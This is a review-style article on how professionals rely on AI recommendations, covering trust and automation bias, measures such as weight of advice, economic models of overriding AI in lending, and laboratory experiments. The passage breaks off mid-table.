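# Relying on AI advice when a professional makes the final decision

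## What it means to rely on AI advice well

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision and remains responsible for it. Banks use it for lending and investment advice, recruiters for sorting applications, clinics for diagnosis and public offices for assessing claims. The case for it rests partly on human control and partly on the hope of complementarity, which means that a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. Often this doesn't happen. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to many experiments in which the pair did worse than the AI alone. Researchers therefore want to know when people follow AI advice too much or too little, what their employers can do about it, and whether working with the advice weakens the judgement people need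 to check it.

The owner of a small firm asks a bank for a loan, and the bank's AI system rates the loan as acceptable or too risky. The bank's adviser has read the accounts and met the owner, and may have information the system lacks, such as a large order that came in last week. She signs the recommendation to the client and answers for it if it turns out badly. Researchers have run an experiment with working bank staff in a similar position. An adviser here is anyone who receives an AI recommendation and makes the final decision or signs the final advice, including a recruiter with a ranked list of candidates or a doctor with a marked-up scan. An override is a decision by the adviser that departs from the AI's recommendation.

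### Trust and reliance

The adviser's trust in the system is separate from her reliance on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what she does with the advice, whether she follows it, adjusts towards it or overrides it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and circumstances limit how far that intention becomes behaviour. An adviser may trust the rating but have no time to look at it, or distrust it but follow it anyway because overriding it would mean filling in a form and persuading a manager.

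Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on the AI and how reliable it is in the case at hand. Lee and See compared the system's capabilities with the person's attitude (trust) rather than their behaviour (reliance), and added two refinements. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An adviser with poor resolution trusts a mediocre system about as much as a good one. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than the whole. If the bank's ratings were excellent for firms with ten years of accounts but poor for firms with one, an adviser whose trust was right on average would still trust the ratings too much for the newer firms.

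### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary for describing reliance on automation predates modern AI and comes from autopilots, alarms and process control. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is overreliance on automation, from disuse, which is its neglect or underuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which become frequent when designers set an alarm without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. They used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a task with little regard for how this affects the performance of the people who do the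 rest of the job.

Misuse and disuse are now called over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is following wrong AI advice when one's own judgement or a reasonable check would have done better. Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting correct AI advice. Both terms describe what happened in a given case, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies in people. A tendency may not cause harm in a particular case. For example, an adviser who dislikes algorithms is right to ignore an algorithm's rating when the rating is wrong.

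Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA on the same research programme, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the experimenters told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events, and another six times it recommended something that the other instruments contradicted. On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (an error of omission), against 0.18 for the students without an aid,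 and they followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (an error of commission). Only one aided student followed none of them.

In Skitka's report, the aided students did better overall than the unaided ones, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They got about eleven more events right because of correct prompts and about six fewer because of the aid's failures. They estimated that its recommendations were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. They followed two thirds of its bad advice, even though a questionnaire on trust would have shown them to be rather wary.

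Pilots showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who also used simulated flights, found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming cues that had not been there. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of such studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, affects both novices and experts, and cannot be overcome by simple practice.

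*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the tendency to discount algorithmic advice, especially after seeing it err. In the first study, participants played admissions officers and forecast the later success of business-school applicants. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts beside the true results, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. All then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus on ten further applicants. Across five studies, people who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after the same mistake. But participants chose once for all ten forecasts, rather than file by file as a bank adviser does, so the experiment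 cannot show whether they would have rejected the model's bad forecasts or its good ones.

### Measures of reliance

To judge reliance in a single case, a researcher needs to know what the adviser would have decided alone, what the AI recommended, what she finally decided and what the right answer was. Most experiments obtain the first of these by asking for an answer before showing the advice. In a yes-or-no decision where that first answer differs from the advice, exactly one of the two is right, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four possible outcomes:

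- The AI is right and the adviser switches to its answer: correct AI reliance.
- The AI is right and she keeps her own wrong answer: incorrect self-reliance, a form of under-reliance.
- The AI is wrong and she gives up her own right answer: over-reliance.
- The AI is wrong and she keeps her own right answer: correct self-reliance.

Two rates condense the list. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, print the formulas, which come to this in plain terms:

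Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

An ideal adviser scores 100% on both rates. Neither rate covers cases where the adviser's first answer already matched the AI's advice, because her final answer then doesn't show whether the advice influenced her. The advice may still have made her more confident or led her not to check the accounts again.

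For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the adviser puts the chance of default at 10%, the AI puts it at 20% and she settles on 14%, she has moved four of the ten points towards the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.4. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of its source suggested low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. An average of 0.5 can mean that everyone split the difference, or that half adopted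 the advice fully and half ignored it. The weight also doesn't measure whether people moved towards the truth. The right weight depends on what the advice adds to what the adviser already knows, which is the starting point for economic models of advice.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers measure results instead of classifying individual decisions. They compare the accuracy of a person with AI advice to that of the person alone. Comparing it to the accuracy of the AI alone is a stricter test, and is necessary for any claim of complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. The bank and its client care about accuracy, but they can't tell from a disappointing overall figure whether the adviser followed the AI's advice too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases.

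### A hundred loan files

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose the adviser and the AI each make a yes-or-no judgment on 100 loan files. Both are right in 58 files, only the AI is right in 22, only the adviser is right in 12, and neither is right in 8. On their own, the adviser scores 70 and the AI scores 80. They disagree in 34 files. If she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with her, her final score depends only on what she does with those 34.

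| What the adviser does when she and the AI disagree | Right decisions out of 100 | Disagreements in which she follows the AI | Final decisions that match the AI | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 | 0% | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows it 90% of the time, regardless of merit | 79 | 90% | 97% | 90% | 10% |
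| Follows it in 90% of the files where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong | 85 | 72% | 91% | 90% | 60% |
| Always picks the right answer | 92 | 65% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

The adviser who follows the AI 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, gets 79 files right. These are the 58 where both answers are right, 90% of the 22 where only the AI is right, and 10% of the 12 where only the adviser is right. The selective adviser gets 60% of those 12 instead, for a total of 85. No adviser can get more than 92 files right by choosing between the two answers, since both are wrong in the remaining 8.

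The column of matching decisions shows that a high agreement rate is not by itself evidence of over-reliance. An adviser with perfect judgement about when to defer would match the AI in 88 files out of 100, and 66 of those matches would have occurred even if she had never looked at the rating. A manager who saw only the agreement rate might wrongly suspect her of accepting the AI's ratings without checking them.

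Now suppose the bank tells the adviser who follows indiscriminately to be more sceptical, and she cuts her rate of following from 90% to 72% without getting better at spotting bad ratings. Her score falls from 79 to about 77, because the AI is right in more of the disputed files than she is. The selective adviser also follows 72% of the time but scores 85. The two follow the AI equally often, and the selective adviser makes about eight more correct decisions per hundred entirely because of a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

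Guo and colleagues start from a contradiction that the same adviser illustrates. She scores 79, slightly worse than the AI alone, which suggests that she should have followed it more. But she also makes 13 more errors than she would with perfect selection, and about 11 of them come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. To resolve this, they define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then divide the lost performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They measure both against the gap between the score of the better party alone (here 80) and the score from the best possible selection between their answers (here 92).

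The selective adviser gains 5 of the 12 available points. Someone who followed the AI as often as she does, but chose the files perfectly, would score 89.4, so 2.6 of her 7 missing points are reliance loss and 4.4 are discrimination loss. The adviser who follows 90% of the time regardless has 8.6 points of reliance loss and 4.4 of discrimination loss. Following less often would recover those 8.6 points only if she stopped following in the right files. If she could not pick out those files, her score would fall, as the drop to 77 shows.

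Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the gap between their performance and the ceiling, the best they could have achieved, came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. However, this ceiling, like the 92 in the example, assumes near-perfect knowledge of which answer is right, which no adviser has when she signs. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate of the ceiling.

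The framework also evaluates decisions by their payoffs rather than by the number of errors. Counting errors would miss that a loan that defaults and a sound loan refused do not cost the same, and that following a wrong rating is a smaller fault if the professional's own answer was no more likely to be right.

### What researchers have measured so far

There is no settled standard for appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it and found three definitions. Ten experiments used what the paper calls the traditional view, which compares only the person's final answer with the advice. Another ten compared the person's first and final answers, as the four outcomes above do. Two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

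The choice of definition changes the findings. Under the traditional view, the adviser who always keeps her own answer over-relies on the AI in the 8 files where they both make the same mistake, even if she has never opened the AI's rating. The definition that compares first and final answers leaves those files out. The choice of denominator also changes the rate. The selective adviser gives up a right answer in 4.8 of the 12 files where only she was right, a rate of 40%. Raees and Papangelis divide by all disagreements in their formula for over-reliance, which gives a rate of 14% for the same conduct. Readers can't compare two published rates of over-reliance without checking what each author divided by.

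The experiments behind these measures also differed from work at a bank. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay people or crowd workers as participants, 7 used a simulated AI, and 20 had participants answer before seeing the advice. In ordinary work, the rating often arrives with the file and nobody records a first answer, so an employer may be able to measure little more than the agreement rate. The bank may also never learn whether a client it turned away would have repaid.

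Most of the measures of reliance assume that the adviser can accept or reject a recommendation and that the right answer is known. Neither assumption holds when a language model drafts the whole letter to the client. The adviser may keep the draft's figures, soften its conclusion and delete a paragraph. Raees and Papangelis regard measures for that kind of reliance as highly underexplored.

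## Economic models of following and overriding AI advice

AI advice could never make an ideal adviser's decisions worse. She would know how reliable the AI was and how much of its information she already had, and thinking would take her no effort. She could therefore give each recommendation the weight it deserved and ignore the worthless ones. Economists who study reliance usually start with this ideal adviser and remove one of her advantages. In some models, she overrates her own judgement or counts the same evidence twice. In others, she reasons correctly, but checking a file takes effort or a mistake would damage her career. The models imply different remedies, some of which would make things worse if an employer had misjudged its adviser's problem.

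### Accuracy at each AI probability

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper revised in August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) try to do without a theory of how the adviser thinks. Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability x that a loan will default, meaning that 70% of the loans it rates at 70% do default. The researchers show people these probabilities, let them decide, and record how often their decisions are correct at each value of x. They call the resulting curve V(x).

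The curve can then be compared with the accuracy of letting the AI decide alone. If the AI puts the chance of default at x, choosing the more likely outcome will be right with probability max{x, 1−x}, which is 90% when x is either 90% or 10%. Suppose that people who see "90%" get only 84% of those cases right. They must be overriding the AI too often or in the wrong cases, and the bank would gain six percentage points of accuracy by leaving them out. If people who see "50%" get 62% right, they are twelve points more accurate than the AI alone. This comparison is the basis for selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest.

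An ideal adviser's curve would never fall below max{x, 1−x}, because she could always do as well as the AI by copying it. A bank with ideal advisers would therefore have no reason to automate anything. Wherever advisers' actual curve falls below that line, it is evidence that they are using the advice poorly.

The shape of the curve also determines how much of the AI's assessment to show. Suppose the AI gives half of a batch of files a 20% chance of default and the other half 80%. If the bank shows the adviser these figures, her accuracy will be the average of V(20%) and V(80%). If it tells her only that half the batch will default, her accuracy will be V(50%). When the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like a bowl, that average is never lower than V(50%), so showing the figures can't reduce accuracy. The same argument applies to any other way of making the AI's assessment less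 precise.

The curve need not be convex. If precise AI information made people stop looking for evidence themselves, the curve could dip in places, and the bank would do better to withhold some figures. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment with recruiters in which a less precise AI led to better decisions overall.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on a task anyone can attempt, judging whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. The AI was GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, without internet access. The participants, American adults recruited online, could search the web. They received 35 cents for each right answer and a chance of a further $20, and learned after each statement whether it was true.

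In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%. But when the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by copying it. When it gave 50%, they got 62% right. The curve of their accuracy against the AI's probability was close to convex.

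The researchers used this curve to predict how accurate people would be under five policies, then tested all five on new participants in the second stage.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides the confident cases; people see its probability in the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides the confident cases; people judge the rest without its individual assessments | 74.8% | 74.7% |
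| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three broad probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, and the policies that combined people with selective automation performed best, as expected. But the method overestimated how much showing people the AI's probability helps when they must make all the decisions. It predicted a gain of 6.2 points, and the measured gain was 3.5. For a bank that must leave the decision with an adviser, this gain is the most important figure. A joint test of the predictions gave a p-value of 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the errors as a whole. They arose partly because people did slightly worse in the second stage, even under the policy they had used in the first.

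The top two rows of the table differ by only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability in the remaining cases made almost no difference. People and AI both contributed, but by handling different cases. When people decided every case and saw the AI's probability, they spent about 45 seconds on each statement. Selective automation with disclosure also cut this average to about 20 seconds across all statements, including those no person saw.

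### Why people overrode good advice

The participants gave the AI too little influence over their answers. They may have doubted the AI or put too much faith in their own information. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers people gave without AI help to estimate how much their own information was worth. They then compared how far people's answers moved in response to that information and to the AI's probability with how far those answers should ideally have moved.

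Participants' main mistake was overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' simulation, correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting participants' neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Perfect use of both their own information and the AI would have raised it by 2.2. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, and it assumes that all participants combined evidence by the same rule.

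Bank advisers may not behave the same way. An earlier experiment with radiologists, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, found the reverse. The doctors judged their own information fairly well but gave the AI's too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do and be more suspicious of outside advice. If so, telling advisers to be humbler would do little good, and evidence of the AI's track record might help more.

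The experiment also measured effort crowd-out, which is how much less work people do on a case themselves when AI advice is available. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. Averaged over all statements, seeing the AI's probability reduced time and searching by roughly a tenth. The quality of people's own information barely fell. The share of statements they would have got right from it alone dropped by an estimated 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points where the AI was fairly confident that a statement was false. These small losses are only partly reassuring, because an adviser who skips a meeting with the owner loses more than a participant who skips a web search.

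### A better AI

Because V(x) describes how people respond to a probability, the researchers could estimate the effect of a newer AI without recruiting more participants. They replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But their contribution would shrink to almost nothing, as selective automation would reach 86.7% accuracy, only 0.4 points above Sol alone (calculated before rounding).

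The same estimates are less encouraging for employers who can't automate. If people saw Sol's probabilities and decided every case themselves, they would be right 83.0% of the time. That is far better than the 74.1% estimated for people with GPT-4o. But it is 3.4 points worse than Sol alone, whereas people with GPT-4o were slightly better than GPT-4o alone. Compared with the best policy, leaving every decision to people lowers accuracy by 1.6 points with GPT-4o and 3.7 points with Sol.

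These projections are based on how participants behaved in 2024. People who had worked with Sol for a month might learn to override it less, or might stop checking it altogether. Some of Sol's apparent errors were also not errors. The researchers examined 20 of them by hand and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### The assumption that shared information can break

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption can fail because of information overlap, the share of the AI's information that the adviser already has. For example, two files might both reach the adviser marked "50%". In one, the AI found the evidence evenly balanced. In the other, the AI is certain of the answer, but the bank has blurred its report to show 50% whether the AI predicts default or repayment. If the adviser has exactly the same evidence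 as the AI, her accuracy will be 50% on the first file, where she can only guess, and 100% on the second, where the evidence gives her the answer.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and found a mild case of it in their own data. Statements that the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people working without it. This probably explains why unaided people beat the prediction, and so why the method overstated the value of advice. The overlap was small, with a correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The overlap could be much larger in a bank, where the adviser and the AI may have read the same accounts.

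Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, an adviser and an AI consider a firm as likely to default as to repay, so the odds are 1:1. Both then read the firm's accounts, which favour default by 4:1. On this evidence alone, the adviser puts the chance of default at 80%. The AI has also seen payment records that she hasn't, and these favour repayment by 2:1. Odds from separate pieces of evidence multiply, so the AI's overall odds are 4:1 × 1:2, or 2:1 in favour of default, and it reports a 67% chance. Because the AI has seen all her evidence and more, she should lower her estimate from 80% to 67%.

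If she treats the AI's report as a separate opinion, she will multiply her own odds of 4:1 by the AI's 2:1 and get 8:1, an 89% chance of default. She has become more worried even though the payment records were good news about the firm, because she has counted the accounts twice. This mistake, treating AI advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on facts already counted, is called correlation neglect.

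The example also shows a problem with weight of advice, the usual measure of reliance. The adviser raised her estimate by nine points even though the AI's estimate was thirteen points below hers, so her weight of advice is about −0.67. An experimenter might take that for algorithm aversion, but she had treated the AI's estimate as reliable, independent evidence. Her answer of 89% would have been right if the AI had reached its 67% from entirely different evidence. She needs to know what evidence the AI used to tell whether to raise or lower her estimate.

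### When the pair does worse than the person

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a general model around this mistake. They object that the V(x) approach depends on an assumption that usually fails in the case that interests them most, where human and AI information overlap. Their central result splits the effect of AI advice into two parts:

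Gain from AI advice = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value of the advice is how much it would improve an adviser's decisions if she used it perfectly, given what she already knows. The behavioural penalty is the loss from using the advice imperfectly. When the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the advice makes her decisions worse.

An AI's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will improve a professional's decisions. An AI that reads X-rays very well may add little for a specialist who sees the same things in the same image. A fairly weak signal can help a great deal if it is independent of the professional's own evidence. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand, where the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken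 alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If the two judge from separate evidence and both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%, which could be enough to justify treatment.

To study overlap, the model treats the world as a large collection of small, equally informative clues. The adviser has some of them and the AI has some, and the overlap is the fraction of the AI's clues that she also has. She knows how precise her estimates and the AI's are, meaning how closely they cluster around the truth. Her only mistake is to treat the two as independent. The figures below, calculated from the model's formulas, assume that her estimate, the AI's estimate and the background information available before either looks at the case are all equally precise. They show the percentage change in her expected squared error relative to working alone.

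| Overlap | Reduction possible with ideal use | Lost through double-counting | Actual reduction | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15.9% | 2.6% | 13.3% | Adviser with AI until the AI is about 1.55 times as precise as she is, then AI alone |
| 67% | 9.0% | 5.4% | 3.6% | Adviser alone up to 0.68 times her precision, adviser with AI up to 1.10 times, then AI alone |
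| 85% | 3.9% | 8.3% | −4.4% | Adviser alone until the AI is as precise as she is, then AI alone |

Below 50% overlap, most of the AI's information is new to the professional, and even a weak AI helps. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm because it mostly repeats what she knows and she takes the repetition as confirmation. A stronger AI adds enough new information to make up for this, so complementarity is possible over some range of AI strength. At high overlap, the pair is never the best choice, however good the AI becomes. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is 75% in the case shown here, and it rises as her own information becomes more precise.

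The last column always ends with the AI alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. Automation would never win against an ideal adviser using AI, because she could always add her private information to the AI's. The harm therefore comes from double-counting, which an employer can try to reduce. Amin and colleagues suggest training for advisers, interfaces that separate what is new in the AI's advice from what the adviser already knows, and AI systems trained to predict what people miss. In the loan example, a system that reported "payment records not in your file favour repayment by 2:1" would lead even a naive adviser to 67%.

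Amin and colleagues offer no data of their own and leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research. They argue, however, that overlap depends mainly on the field of work rather than on the AI, because an AI that learns more from the same sources picks up clues the professional has and clues she lacks in roughly constant proportions. A bank would change the overlap by connecting its system to a new source, such as live payment data, but probably not by buying a more powerful model to read the same accounts.

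### The cost of checking

In the models so far the adviser has been trying to get the answer right and failing. She may also reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes her choice as one between accepting the AI's answer and working out her own. She receives a reward for a right decision and a penalty for a wrong one, and working out her own answer takes effort. She will accept the AI's answer unless

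her accuracy − the AI's accuracy > cost of effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right decision is worth £100 to a loan officer, a wrong one costs her £300, and she would pay £20 to avoid spending an afternoon checking the accounts. She will then accept the AI's rating unless she expects to be at least five percentage points more accurate than it is. With a four-point advantage she will still follow the AI, which is the right choice given her own payoffs. But the bank may have thousands of pounds at stake in the loan and would much rather she checked the accounts.

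Training her to judge the AI's accuracy better would not help, because she has judged it correctly. The bank would have to make checking easier or give her a larger share of the consequences.

An employer could also change who makes the decision, or what kind of AI it buys. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider an employer who can give authority to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices match the employer's aims more closely, but only the person can be motivated to find out more about the options. When the employer wants that effort, it becomes more likely to give the person authority, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. If the AI is nearly always right, or will decide in any case, the person has less reason to work on a file because her work will rarely change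 the outcome.

The effect of a better AI also depends on how accurately people judge it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who chooses between doing each project more carefully and completing more projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI lets her spend less time on each project and get more done. If she overrates it, she cuts her effort too far, and over some range of AI capability, improving the AI lowers the pair's total output. If she underrates it, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly. Overrating the AI is therefore the more dangerous error in this model. Underrating it can even benefit the firm, which pays for the AI on every project and so may want her to complete fewer projects, with more care, than she would choose.

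Qi and Wang also review related models. In one by Bastani and Cachon, a more reliable AI makes it harder to design a contract that keeps people vigilant. In another by De Véricourt and Gurkan, supervisors may never find out whether the machine is better than they are, because of how they choose which outputs to verify.

The fact-checking experiment is some evidence against the strongest version of these worries. People did work less when the AI was confident, but the resulting loss was too small to justify hiding the AI's assessment. Participants earned money for each right answer and had a search link, so checking took little effort relative to the reward. The effort models would predict a small effect here and a larger one when a check takes an afternoon.

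### Blame and reputation

A professional who wrongly overrides the AI may end up worse off than one who makes an equally bad decision by following it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) add this extra penalty to an otherwise standard model for two reasons. Departing from a recommendation can trigger an audit or expose a doctor to a malpractice claim. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they may measure losses relative to the recommended action.

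Suppose a bank loses 1 unit when its adviser refuses a sound loan and 4 units when she makes a bad one. The bank wants her to lend whenever the chance of default is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose she personally loses a further 4 units if she lends against the AI's recommendation and the firm defaults. When the AI recommends refusal, she will lend only if the chance of default is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 4), or about 11%. If she puts a firm's chance of default at 15% after taking the AI's warning into account, she will refuse a loan that the bank would want her to make.

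The loan officer believes the AI as much as she should, so testing her beliefs would reveal no error. The loss comes from her choice not to act on what she knows about the firm. McLaughlin and Spiess show that in extreme cases this can make any recommendation worse than none. The distortion disappears when she is certain of the answer, since she has no mistake to fear, and is largest in hard cases where either choice could easily be wrong. It is also likely to be stronger when the AI advises against a loan, because everyone can see a loan that goes bad, but nobody finds out that a rejected firm would have repaid.

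McLaughlin and Spiess recommend changing the AI's output. If professionals are afraid to override a particular recommendation, the AI should give it less often than would be best if they had no such fear. It could also answer "don't know" in borderline cases, leaving the professional to use her own judgement. If decisions made after a "don't know" attract no extra blame, some policy of this kind always does at least as well as the better of the professional and the AI working alone. Where the AI gives a risk score instead of a recommendation, withholding middling scores can have a similar effect. This would deprive an ideal decision-maker of useful information, and it helps only because the professional would otherwise have treated the score as an instruction.

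Career concerns can also lead people to override advice they should follow. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, considers workers who differ in skill and who reveal something about their ability when they follow or override an algorithm. Low-skill workers would do best to follow it, but doing so may show that they have nothing to add, so they sometimes override it when they shouldn't. Weitzner connects this with the fear that AI will replace many workers.

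The two models make opposite predictions about the same adviser because they make different assumptions about what her manager will conclude. She has a reason to follow the AI's advice too often if her bank investigates every bad loan made against it, and a reason to override it too often if the bank is considering which advisers it still needs. Many banks may be doing both, and the theory can't predict which pressure will be stronger.

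### Where the models agree and conflict

In all these models, people who use a more accurate AI do not necessarily make better decisions. Any harm from an informative AI depends on some feature of the person or the job, whether a mistaken belief, the effort required or a private interest. If that feature stays the same as AI improves, the case for letting the AI decide alone generally gets stronger. The model of Athey and colleagues is a partial exception, because an employer may keep an adviser in charge to secure her effort.

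The models predict errors in different directions. Overconfident people and people protecting a reputation for skill follow the AI too little, while people avoiding work or blame follow it too much. Someone who double-counts evidence can appear to do either. In the loan example, she moved away from the AI's figure, but if the AI's extra evidence had also favoured default, she would have moved too far in the right direction.

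The two models also lead to conflicting advice on what to show the adviser. Agarwal and colleagues would automate the confident cases and disclose the AI's probability in the uncertain ones. McLaughlin and Spiess would withhold it in some of those uncertain cases. The choice would have made little difference in the fact-checking experiment, where disclosure in the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, but nobody there faced blame for overriding the AI. The models also differ on where people do the most harm. The fact-checkers did the most harm when they overrode a confident AI. An adviser who fears blame will rarely do that, and her worst decisions will be on borderline files, which selective automation would leave to her.

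A bank could run small trials to find out which problem it has. If managers could no longer see which decisions were overrides, an adviser who feared blame would override more, one who was protecting her reputation would override less, and one who was merely overconfident would not change. If the bank made the accounts quicker to check, an adviser who had been saving effort would do more of her own work. If the system listed the documents behind each rating, only an adviser who had been double-counting would have a reason to change how she combined the rating with her own view. Neither a change in the override rate nor the agreement rate would show by itself that decisions had improved.

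## Laboratory experiments on following wrong advice

A bank may not learn for years which of its AI's ratings were wrong. The wrong ratings will also tend to be on difficult cases, which an adviser might have misjudged without the AI. In a laboratory, researchers can use questions with known answers and choose when the advice is wrong.

In the standard design, participants answer each question before and after seeing the advice. If the researcher randomly chooses which questions come with wrong advice, the questions with right and wrong advice will be equally hard on average, so any difference in the final answers beyond chance must come from the advice. But writing down a first answer may make people think harder or make them reluctant to change their minds.

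Three research teams that published in 2026 compared people who had advice with people who had none, without asking anyone for a first answer. This is closer to a bank where the rating arrives with the file. But it shows only how many right answers people lost on average, not which people lost them.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots, the main dispute was whether people listen to algorithms too little or too much. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoided a statistical model after watching it make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

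The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had no record of errors. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This under-reliance is a reason to be careful about applying results from lay participants to bank staff.

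### Right and wrong answers to the same puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles. A third worked alone, and the rest could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Because the researchers dictated the answers, it matters little that GPT-4o is now an old model.

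People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the AI's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows how often they solved the puzzles in this experiment and in a later one that added incentives. The AI columns include puzzles on which people did not open the chat.

| Experiment | Without AI | AI has the right answer | AI has the wrong answer |
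|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
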